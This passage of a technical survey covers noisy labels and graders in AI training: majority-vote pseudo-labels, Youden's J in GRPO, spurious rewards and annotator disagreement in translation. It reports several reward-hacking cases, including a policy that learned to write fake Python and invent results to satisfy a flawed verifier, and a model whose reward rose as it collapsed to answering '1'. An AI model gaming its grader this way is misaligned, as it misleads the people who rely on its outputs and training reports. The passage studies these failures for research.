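The team also simulated judges of varying accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true verdicts, down to 50% accuracy, or chance. Success rates were similar for judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with the true labels. This is encouraging for tasks without labels, but random flips are a mild kind of error. A real judge might repeatedly accept the same kind of failure, such as any attempt that ends with a confident summary, and the memory would then fill up with versions of one false lesson. That may partly explain why a later audit found so many failed attempts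 among the "successes" in a ReasoningBank memory.

A verdict on the whole attempt also doesn't show which step to learn from. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this for agents that repair software. They took a failed attempt, restored the computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of these continuations that succeeded is an estimate of

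$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{history up to step } t],$$

given the steps the agent has left. If $V$ is 0.6 before a step and 0.1 after it, the agent lost most of its chance there, even if the first error message appeared 20 steps later.

The main experiment covered 47 failed attempts and used 15,576 continuations. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read each attempt and either named the first mistake or answered "no mistake". The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 107 of the 162 steps they named (66%), and only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where it fell most. The two GPT-6 judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful attempts.

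A human annotator with a software background also found this difficult. The annotator wrongly flagged only one of the ten successful attempts, but when the team tested 10 steps the annotator had named, 5 showed no fall in $V$. By contrast, agreement was nearly perfect on Tyen's puzzles, where each step was either valid or invalid.

A step can be a real mistake without lowering $V$, because the agent may usually recover from it. The judges' labels could therefore identify real mistakes and still be poor guides to where this agent's attempts went wrong. When Shen and colleagues used the labels to decide where to abandon an attempt and start again, expected success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. Using their own measurements instead raised it from 44% to 57%. These measurements took about 331 continuations for each failed attempt, and they were possible only because software tests, which conversations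 lack, showed which continuations had succeeded.

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from a true label, because a good decision sometimes fails by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 imaginary work tasks, each with two tools. Past records showed that the better tool worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run.

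Even though the fresh session also had the full record of both tools, the eleven models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson from the unlucky failure. They did so in 0.4% of cases when the lesson came from a success or the memory held an irrelevant fact. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a reader might reasonably have suspected that the better tool had just broken.

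Bad luck affected the next decision in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, but had little or no effect in the Claude and GPT models. The worse tool's share dropped to 3.1% when Nakayashiki used the same instruction for successes and failures and allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change. The study tested single choices in artificial tasks, so it doesn't show how often luck misleads agents doing real work.

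### Majority answers as labels

Reinforcement learning needs a label for every prompt, and one can be made from the model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which is used in place of the correct answer. A program then rewards every output that matches it. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

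Suppose the policy answers Natalia's problem four times and gets 144, 144, 144 and 72, where 72 is correct. The majority vote makes 144 the pseudo-label, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives each wrong answer an advantage of 0.58 and the right answer −1.73. The update makes the policy more likely to answer 144, which makes 144 more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

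Training a model on its own majority answers can ruin it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained this way came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, so training would have seemed to be going well to anyone watching only the reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on AIME problems that were too hard for the model from the start. Almost all of the majority answers used as labels were wrong, and the model's answers to each problem became nearly unanimous as its accuracy fell to zero.

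Performance usually improves early and then collapses. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the collapse was worse with more training problems and when the original model's answers were more varied. The underlying reason, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), is that the vote comes from the model itself, so agreement does not independently guarantee that an answer is correct.

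GRPO adds to the danger by giving extra weight to rarer outcomes. If 9 of 10 outputs agree, each of the nine gets an advantage of 0.33. If only 3 agree and the other seven are all different, each of the three gets 1.53. Training therefore pushes harder towards the most common answer when fewer outputs agree on it. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) avoids this by rewarding the most common answer only when it wins clearly, and otherwise learning only from answers that are probably wrong.

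In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with majority labels. Performance improved at first but soon deteriorated. When they removed only the wrong pseudo-labels, training stayed stable, which shows that false labels were the main cause of the collapse. They used the answer key to find the wrong labels, so this isn't a practical remedy.

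They then considered which questions would be most worth paying someone to answer. Their measure compares the advantages $A$ that the outputs would get from the true label with the advantages $\tilde{A}$ they get from the pseudo-label:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

For the answers 144, 144, 144 and 72, where 72 is correct, the true label reverses every advantage, and $s$ is 4, the largest possible value for a group of four. If the last answer had been 100 instead, all four would be wrong, so the true label would make every advantage zero, and $s$ would be 2. The label would stop the policy from learning 144, but there would be no right answer to reinforce. A label is therefore most useful when the policy sometimes gets the question right but its majority answer is usually wrong.

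Calculating $s$ requires the true label, so the team's method, CARE, estimates it. One small network predicts whether the majority answer is right, and CARE keeps the pseudo-labels that look reliable. For the doubtful questions, a second network predicts $s$. CARE gets true labels for the questions with the highest predictions and drops the other doubtful ones from training. With true labels for 20% of the questions, CARE consistently beat training on majority answers alone in mathematics and logic, and its results came much closer to those of training with every label. The choice of questions mattered, since labeling randomly selected ones didn't prevent the collapse in the preliminary tests.

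Majority voting doesn't transfer easily to translation. The program counts identical answers, so "We'll see", "We shall see", "Time will tell" and "One will see well" would get one vote each. Grouping them by meaning would require judging which are equivalent, and a model that misunderstands the French could make the same mistake in every translation. Labels can be bought, but they cost more than in mathematics, where one correct answer lets a program mark every output for that question throughout training. A translator would have to read all four translations and any new ones the policy produced later.

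## How label errors change what a model learns

Besides majority votes, false labels can come from mistakes in answer keys and in the programs and judges that apply them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention programs that reject "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2", and language models that approve a response consisting of a single colon. Some of these mistakes only slow training, while others teach the policy wrong answers.

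### False positives, false negatives and Youden's J

A false positive is a bad output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is the difference between them:

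$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0, because it accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate. A negative J means the grader accepts bad outputs more often than good ones.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two graders on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

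### From J to the training update

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with an unreliable grader. Suppose that a share $b$ of the policy's outputs for some prompt is bad. The mean reward $q$ is then

$$q = (1-b)\,\text{TPR} + b\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - bJ.$$

Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Good outputs earn an average reward of TPR and bad ones an average of FPR, so their average advantages are

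$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{\text{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{bJ}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{(1-b)J}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Because the standard deviation is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Good outputs become more likely when J is positive, and bad outputs become more likely when it is negative. When J is 0, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts.

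Suppose a grader accepts 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, so J, the difference between those rates, is 0.5. If the policy is right half the time, the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Normalizing the rewards with these values gives accepted outputs an advantage of 0.90 and rejected ones −1.11. Good outputs get 0.90 80% of the time and −1.11 the other 20%, for an average of 0.50, while bad outputs average −0.50. With a perfect grader, the averages would be 1 and −1. This grader penalizes one good output in five but still moves the policy in the right direction, at about half strength.

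Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation for how the share of bad outputs changes during training, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

If J is above 0, the share of bad outputs keeps falling towards zero, however unreliable the grader is. The paper therefore concludes that errors of this kind change the speed of learning but not its end point, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. But by the equation above, getting from 50% bad outputs to 1% with the 0.8 and 0.3 grader takes about four and a half times as many steps as with a perfect grader. This is because once 99% of the outputs are good, the grader rejects about 20 good outputs in every 100 and at most one bad one.

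These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The probability that the grader accepts an output must depend only on whether the output is good or bad. The updates must be small, and the policy must already occasionally produce good outputs for training to reinforce. Training must also omit the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. With that penalty, the policy settles at a level of accuracy that depends on J, so an unreliable grader also affects the final accuracy.

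### The test on Python programs

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real tests on each program and flipped some of the results at random. They did five runs of 1,410 steps in each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

| J | Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
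|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, and a J only slightly below 0 was enough to ruin the model. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

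The formula can explain why the two graders with a J of 0.3 gave different results. If every problem had the starting success rate of 12.8%, the gap $J/\sigma$ would be 1.56 for the grader that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. When good programs are rare, a grader that accepts only good programs gives each one it accepts a large advantage.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that a model could learn despite many random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of outputs, which reversed the sign of each advantage. If a group is reversed with probability $p$, both J and the ratio of the expected advantage to the correct one are $1-2p$. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average test score stayed within one point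 of the 89.0% it reached with accurate tests, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The study was small, and its confidence interval at 20% allows for a loss of 2.9 points.

Plesner and colleagues sampled new grading errors each time a problem came up in training, so if the grader reversed the rewards for a problem on one pass through the data, it would probably get them right on the next. A wrong entry in an answer key, by contrast, produces the same wrong rewards on every pass.

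### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Earlier experiments seemed to show that even a J of 0 or below did little harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. In one version, they kept only the questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong according to the answer key, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. In another, they gave each output a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

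The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Correct labels raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, incorrect labels by 24.1 and coin tosses by 21.4. According to the theory, coin tosses should have had no systematic effect and incorrect labels should have made the model worse.

The same spurious rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. Shao and colleagues warn researchers against relying on Qwen models alone, and they do not conclude that labels are unnecessary. They attribute Qwen's improvement to training bringing out a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

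Random rewards give every kind of output an average advantage of zero, so something else must have favoured the answers with code. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the policy in one step. They argue that clipping favours outputs the model already prefers. When they removed it, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. Rad's equation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes steps too small for clipping to matter.

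Others dispute that explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi cite the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8% of the time. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the models' training data ended, Shao's spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

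### Training on answers that were really wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked whether labels treated as incorrect were actually incorrect. In a random sample of 20 items from Shao's dataset of supposedly wrong answers, 8 answers were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, compared the dataset's answers with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch matches the comparison program missed. Finally, they checked 100 items by hand and found no errors.

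This process removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 questions with wrong answers. Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on them and compared it with a model trained on correct answers. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. In Shao's experiment, the difference between correct and incorrect labels on MATH-500 had been only 5 points.

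The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. It did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems with several attempts. Its average reward during training was much higher than that of the model trained on correct answers. The wrong labels were the mistakes the model already made most often, so they were easy to reproduce.

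Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average with 10% of the labels wrong, and by 9.8 with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, including one that corrects the rewards for a known error rate, which they gave the true rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than plain GRPO with correct labels.

Zhu and Kang's experiment undermines the claim that wrong answers are almost as useful as right ones, but they go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. Mislabeled answers can't explain the gains from coin tosses, because those rewards never depended on an answer. Zhu and Kang also trained a model on random labels, and it ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started, but those labels were random whole numbers used as the answer key. Such a key almost never rewards a right answer and sometimes gives a large advantage to a lucky wrong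 guess, whereas a coin toss rewards answers regardless of whether they are right.

People make mistakes in the answer keys of real datasets, and these may do more or less harm than mistakes from a model. Zhu and Kang studied them in Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. They had one person propose corrections to 600 items from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and another verify them. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected items than on the originals. The test set had been corrected separately, so the gains didn't come from learning mistakes that the test rewarded.

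### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

The seemingly opposite findings that "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and that "noisy data is destructive" come from experiments with different kinds of error. If a grader flips 40% of its verdicts at random, it still accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.2. Right answers are still more likely to be rewarded, and over many samples the difference adds up.

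If the answer key is wrong, right answers never earn a reward. Suppose the key for Natalia's problem says 144, and the policy answers 72 half the time, 144 30% of the time and something else 20% of the time. The verifier rejects every correct 72, so the true positive rate is 0. It accepts 144, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, so the false positive rate is 0.6 and J is −0.6. Each 144 gets an advantage of 1.53 and each 72 gets −0.65. More training makes this worse, because the error in the key is the same every time.

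An average over the whole dataset would hide the problem. If one answer key in ten were wrong in this way and the rest were perfect, the verifier would accept 90% of right answers and about 6% of wrong ones overall, for a J of 0.84. That high average would not make training safe, because GRPO only compares outputs to the same question, and J would be negative on a tenth of the questions. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of results in much the same way, attributing one to random flips and the other to labels that follow the model's own errors.

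A wrong label can teach a model a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such labels "active" and other wrong labels "inactive". An inactive label gives every output a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question but isn't misled. If the label for Natalia's problem were 5,000, for example, it would almost certainly be inactive.

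Training on correctly labeled questions can also improve a model's answers to mislabeled ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the labels wrong, its majority answers at first improved about as fast on the mislabeled questions as on the correctly labeled ones, but later fell behind. This may be why having 10% of the labels wrong hurt Zhu and Kang's model so little.

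A grader can also repeat a mistake across many questions. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed verifiers. One verifier accepted any output that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write something that looked like Python code and make up the result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. Another verifier accepted answers that were close to the correct number. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly everything, and the policy stopped improving.

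A low false positive rate at the start of training did not protect the policy. A verifier flaw that few outputs trigger hardly affects J, but once the policy learns to trigger it, the false positive rate rises and J falls. Consistent false negatives did less harm in these experiments. When a verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and kept learning.

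### A task with a thousand right answers

In arithmetic, a policy can change its format and still give the right answer. In translation, avoiding what the verifier rejects may mean giving up a good translation. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 valid translations, the policy produces each of them equally often and never makes a mistake, and the verifier accepts only the reference. The chance that a group of 16 outputs includes the reference is

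$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016.$$

In about 98.4% of groups, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing. In the remaining 1.6%, the reference typically appears once and gets an advantage of 3.87, while each of the other 15 translations gets −0.26 even though all 15 are correct.

If half of the policy's outputs were bad instead, the verifier would accept 0.1% of the good ones and none of the bad ones, so J would be 0.001. That is above 0, and in a narrow sense training would improve the policy, since the one output it reinforces is a good translation. But Rad's analysis requires the verifier to treat all good outputs alike, and this one always accepts the reference and never accepts the other 999 valid translations. As with "On verra bien" earlier, training pushes the policy towards one wording and penalizes good and bad alternatives equally, so a method meant to learn from mistakes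 gets almost no information about which outputs are mistakes.

With more references, the policy learns more often, but it also receives more false penalties until the list is nearly complete. If 10 of the 1,000 valid translations are on the list and the policy makes no mistakes, about 15% of groups contain a match, and an average of about two valid translations per group are penalized. With 100 on the list, 81% of groups contain a match, and the average rises to about 11 of the 16. Real policies produce some translations more often than others, so a reference that is one of the frequent ones would match more often than in this calculation, though long sentences can have far more than 1,000 valid translations.

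Mathematics has a mild form of the same problem. Zhu and Kang found that 9.0% of the items in Shao's dataset of wrong answers had incomplete keys, which listed only some of the valid answers. The model's answers to these items had failed to match the key, so the share in mathematics as a whole is probably lower. Incomplete keys are also easy to repair. If a question has the solutions 12 and −12 and the key lists only 12, someone can add −12.

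A judge who accepts 80% of good translations and 30% of bad ones would have a J of 0.5, which is 500 times that of exact matching in the example. If the judge's mistakes were random, training should still work, but more slowly. But a judge with the same two rates might reject "Time will tell" every time, and the policy would then learn to avoid it even where it was the best choice. Zhu and Kang tested only mathematics and database queries, and Rad and colleagues only Python, so their experiments don't show whether random or consistent mistakes would dominate in translation. Measuring a judge's J would first require a set of translations already sorted into good and bad.

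## Why some tasks have no single correct answer

People often say translations are hard to sort into good and bad because translation is subjective. "Subjective" can refer to at least five different properties. A task can have one of them without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

### Five properties of "subjective" tasks

| Property | Definition | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many good outputs | Even when the situation is fully known, each competent judge accepts several different outputs | Show one judge two different outputs; the judge accepts both | More references |
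| Missing context | The input fits two situations, and an output that is right in one is wrong in the other | Tell the judges which situation applies; their verdicts come together | More context |
| Disagreement between competent judges | Judges who know all the relevant facts give different verdicts on the same output | Ask each judge again later; each repeats the earlier verdict, and they still differ | A distribution of judgements |
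| Quality in degrees | A judge can rank the outputs but has no principled place to divide good from bad | Have one judge rank and then sort the outputs, twice; the ranking stays the same but the dividing line moves | A graded score |
| Late or missing outcome | A later event would show whether the output was right, but the label has to come first | Ask the judges what would settle the matter; they name something that hasn't happened | Waiting for the outcome |

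"Are you coming tomorrow?" can be translated into French with the informal "tu" or the formal "vous". A speaker would say "Tu viens demain ?" to a brother and "Vous venez demain ?" to a new client. The English sentence fits both situations, so the translator needs to know who is speaking to whom. Adding more reference translations would not solve this, because an answer key that listed both sentences would accept the wrong one in either situation.

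If the speaker is talking to a brother, "Est-ce que tu viens demain ?" is also a good translation. Any French speaker would accept both versions, and no fact is missing. The only problem is that the answer key lists too few translations, and here adding another reference does help.

Now suppose the speaker is talking to a new colleague of about the same age. French speakers who know the office and both people might still disagree, with seven out of ten choosing "tu" and three choosing "vous". If they all give the same answers a month later, neither more context nor more reference translations will resolve the disagreement, and an accurate label has to record the seven-to-three split.

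Conversation has the other two properties more often. A friend writes, "I failed my chemistry exam." Most people would rank "I'm so sorry, I know how hard you worked" above "I'm sorry", and "I'm sorry" above "Oh well". But deciding whether "I'm sorry" counts as a good reply is hard. The same person might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday while ranking the three replies the same way both days. Scoring each reply out of ten would keep the ranking and avoid an arbitrary cut-off between good and bad.

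Another possible reply is "Take it again in June, you'll pass." The June results will show whether that was true, so any label given in March is a forecast. The friend will receive only one reply, so nobody will ever find out how they would have reacted to the others.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates missing context from disagreement, using hate speech as its example. One example sentence contains a word that could be an insult or refer to a dog, and knowing which would settle how to label the sentence. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues want a model to set out the possible readings in the first case and the different views in the second. They looked at the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers had paid little attention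 to this distinction.

Confusing the properties can do harm. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications and draws on interviews with ten people who had worked on labeling projects. It distinguishes vague instructions, which a project can rewrite, from items that contain too little information, which need more data or must be removed. It also cites a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected the work and refused to pay for it, although the tasks were probably unclear.

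A split vote doesn't show which property caused it. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), the same split can come from one shared, uncertain judgement or from several definite readings. If half the translators in a group choose "tu", all of them may be unsure, or each may be certain but have a different listener in mind. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes the second pattern among raters labeling toxic comments, who supply their own context when they lack it.

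When raters disagree, averaging their scores can produce a number that matches none of their views. In one dataset, four people rated how nearly "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The mean is 1.25, a weak yes, although two of them had said no and the other two had said yes with some confidence.

Asking the same annotators to label the same items again would help to separate lasting disagreement from uncertainty, but few researchers do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported checking whether annotators agreed with themselves. One of their interviewees, who asked "Like, check over your own work?", had apparently never heard of the idea.

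### The argument, premise by premise

A full argument for Tong and colleagues' caution about translation and dialogue might run as follows:

1. Learning from errors needs a correctness label.
2. A correctness label needs a standard that is independent of the judge.
3. Translation and dialogue have no such standard.
4. Translation and dialogue therefore resist learning from errors.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three premises are too strong.

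Mistake tuning requires each solution to be labelled, because it puts a "correct" or "incorrect" prefix before every one. GRPO needs only numerical scores. Suppose a judge gives four translations 8, 8, 7 and 1 out of ten. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.92, so the advantages are 0.69, 0.69, 0.34 and −1.71. If a harsher judge took a point off every score, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO subtracts the mean. Neither judge has to decide which translations are correct, so relative scores can be enough for training when there are no absolute labels.

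But a relative signal can't show that every output is bad. If four poor translations score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the best of them gets an advantage of 1.41, about twice what the two good translations got in the first group. The signal also can't show when a model should stop revising, since a translation can be better than the last one and still not be good enough.

The second premise depends on what "independent" means. The meaning of "On verra bien" depends on how French speakers use the words, so it isn't independent of all human opinion the way the sum of 48 and 24 is. But any one translator can still be mistaken about it. A correctness label needs only this weaker kind of independence, along with a standard that doesn't shift as the policy changes. Majority voting didn't provide such a standard, because the policy supplied the votes.

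Some researchers would go further and identify the standard with consensus. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, hold that truth outside mathematics is relative and most closely related to agreement. Harvey and colleagues object to treating agreement as proof of a good label, because annotators can share a misunderstanding. Ten English speakers with a little school French might all accept the translation "One will see well" and still be wrong by the standard of people who speak French. If consensus is the standard, a project has to choose whose consensus counts before it collects any labels.

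The third premise is false for a large class of errors. Suppose a French leaflet tells patients not to take more than 2 tablets a day. The translation "Take more than 2 tablets a day" drops the negation, and "Do not take more than 12 tablets a day" changes the number. No competent judge would accept either, even if judges disagreed about the best wording. "Congratulations on passing!" is also clearly wrong as a reply to the friend who failed chemistry. Harvey and colleagues give a similar example from image labeling, where anyone can see that "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photograph of a tree, even without knowing what kind of tree it is.

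Methods that need a yes-or-no verdict on every output are poorly suited to translation and dialogue, especially when the outputs are already decent. A weak policy that drops negations makes plenty of clear mistakes for judges to mark. Once it stops dropping them, more of the remaining differences are like the one between "We'll see" and "Time will tell", where the verdict depends on the listener or the judge. Judges, unlike an answer key, are therefore likely to become less reliable as the policy improves.

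### Disagreement as information

Dataset builders have usually asked several annotators to label each item, kept the majority answer and discarded the rest. Aroyo and Welty criticized this practice by listing seven "myths" of human annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is a sign of poor work and that experts make better annotators.

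Aroyo and Welty asked workers to choose the relation between two highlighted terms in medical sentences. One sentence says that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and all the workers chose "treats". Another says that with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT during the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so, and the workers disagreed. Aroyo and Welty therefore use disagreement to measure how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. The pattern of answers became stable with 15 to 20 workers per sentence.

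Consulting experts didn't remove the disagreement. The medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. They sometimes marked a causal link that the sentence didn't state because they knew it was true. Detailed guidelines can produce agreement without improving the labels. One set told annotators to treat geographical relations as fixed. Under this rule, annotators who read that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the capital must label her as located in the capital.

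In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such disagreement was just noise, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each of about 500 sentence pairs, they asked 50 people to move a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". If people were making random errors around one true answer, a single bell curve should describe their ratings. They compared a single-curve model with one that could use several curves, and checked both against ratings they had held back.

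About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second group of answers. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. This is good evidence that some disagreement is real, but most pairs showed a consensus around one answer. In language tasks, a majority vote therefore summarizes many items fairly but is misleading for others.

A second experiment suggests that giving people more context doesn't always reduce disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people either two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, and asked for the same kind of judgement. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs, though the researchers had expected disagreement to fall. Fatigue may explain some of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read. But fatigue shouldn't divide people into separate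 camps, and the evidence of separate camps was stronger for sentences than for words, though no stronger for paragraphs. Extra context probably helps when it contains the deciding fact, such as who "you" is, but otherwise it may just give people more to interpret differently.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. In one of Plank's examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators could reasonably take that as a yes or a no.

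Plank also takes up an earlier suggestion that "acceptable" may be a more useful idea than "right" where no real ground truth exists. This suits translation, since "We'll see" and "We shall see" can both be acceptable. But the idea doesn't settle what to do about "Time will tell" when some judges accept it and others don't.

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has tested whether models can predict such differences. The first edition included only one subjective task, humour, and the second, in 2023, turned to subjects such as hate speech and misogyny. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would choose, or both.

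The three best systems overall first predicted each annotator's labels and then combined those predictions into a distribution. The winning team found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Predicting individuals' labels was still hard, and in the irony data, which had 506 annotators, only the winner did significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most common label. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether these systems could predict a new annotator's labels.

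### Training on a distribution of labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option, and a hard label keeps only the most common choice. For the new colleague, the soft label is 0.7 for "tu" and 0.3 for "vous", and the hard label is simply "tu". If $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose option $c$ and $q_c$ is the model's probability for it, the training loss is the cross-entropy:

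$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

A hard label uses the same formula with $p$ set to 1 for the winning option and 0 for the rest. The two kinds of label then give different losses for the same prediction:

| Model's probability for "tu" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

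With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of "tu", while with the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each translation. If a model gave "tu" a probability of 0.9, training on the hard label would raise that probability and training on the soft label would lower it.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two on language inference, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy on inference from 51.75% to 55.30% and barely changed it on the other two. They also brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' distributions. The paper reports an average reduction in distance of 32%, but the reductions calculated from its listed results are 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for inference, an average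 of about 20%.

These experiments all used a fixed list of options. That works for choosing between "tu" and "vous", but nobody can list every translation of a sentence and count the votes for each. A developer could instead train a judge to predict what share of people would accept a given translation, and use the predicted share as the reward. A reward of 0.7 would mean that seven in ten people are expected to accept the translation, not that everyone finds it fairly good.

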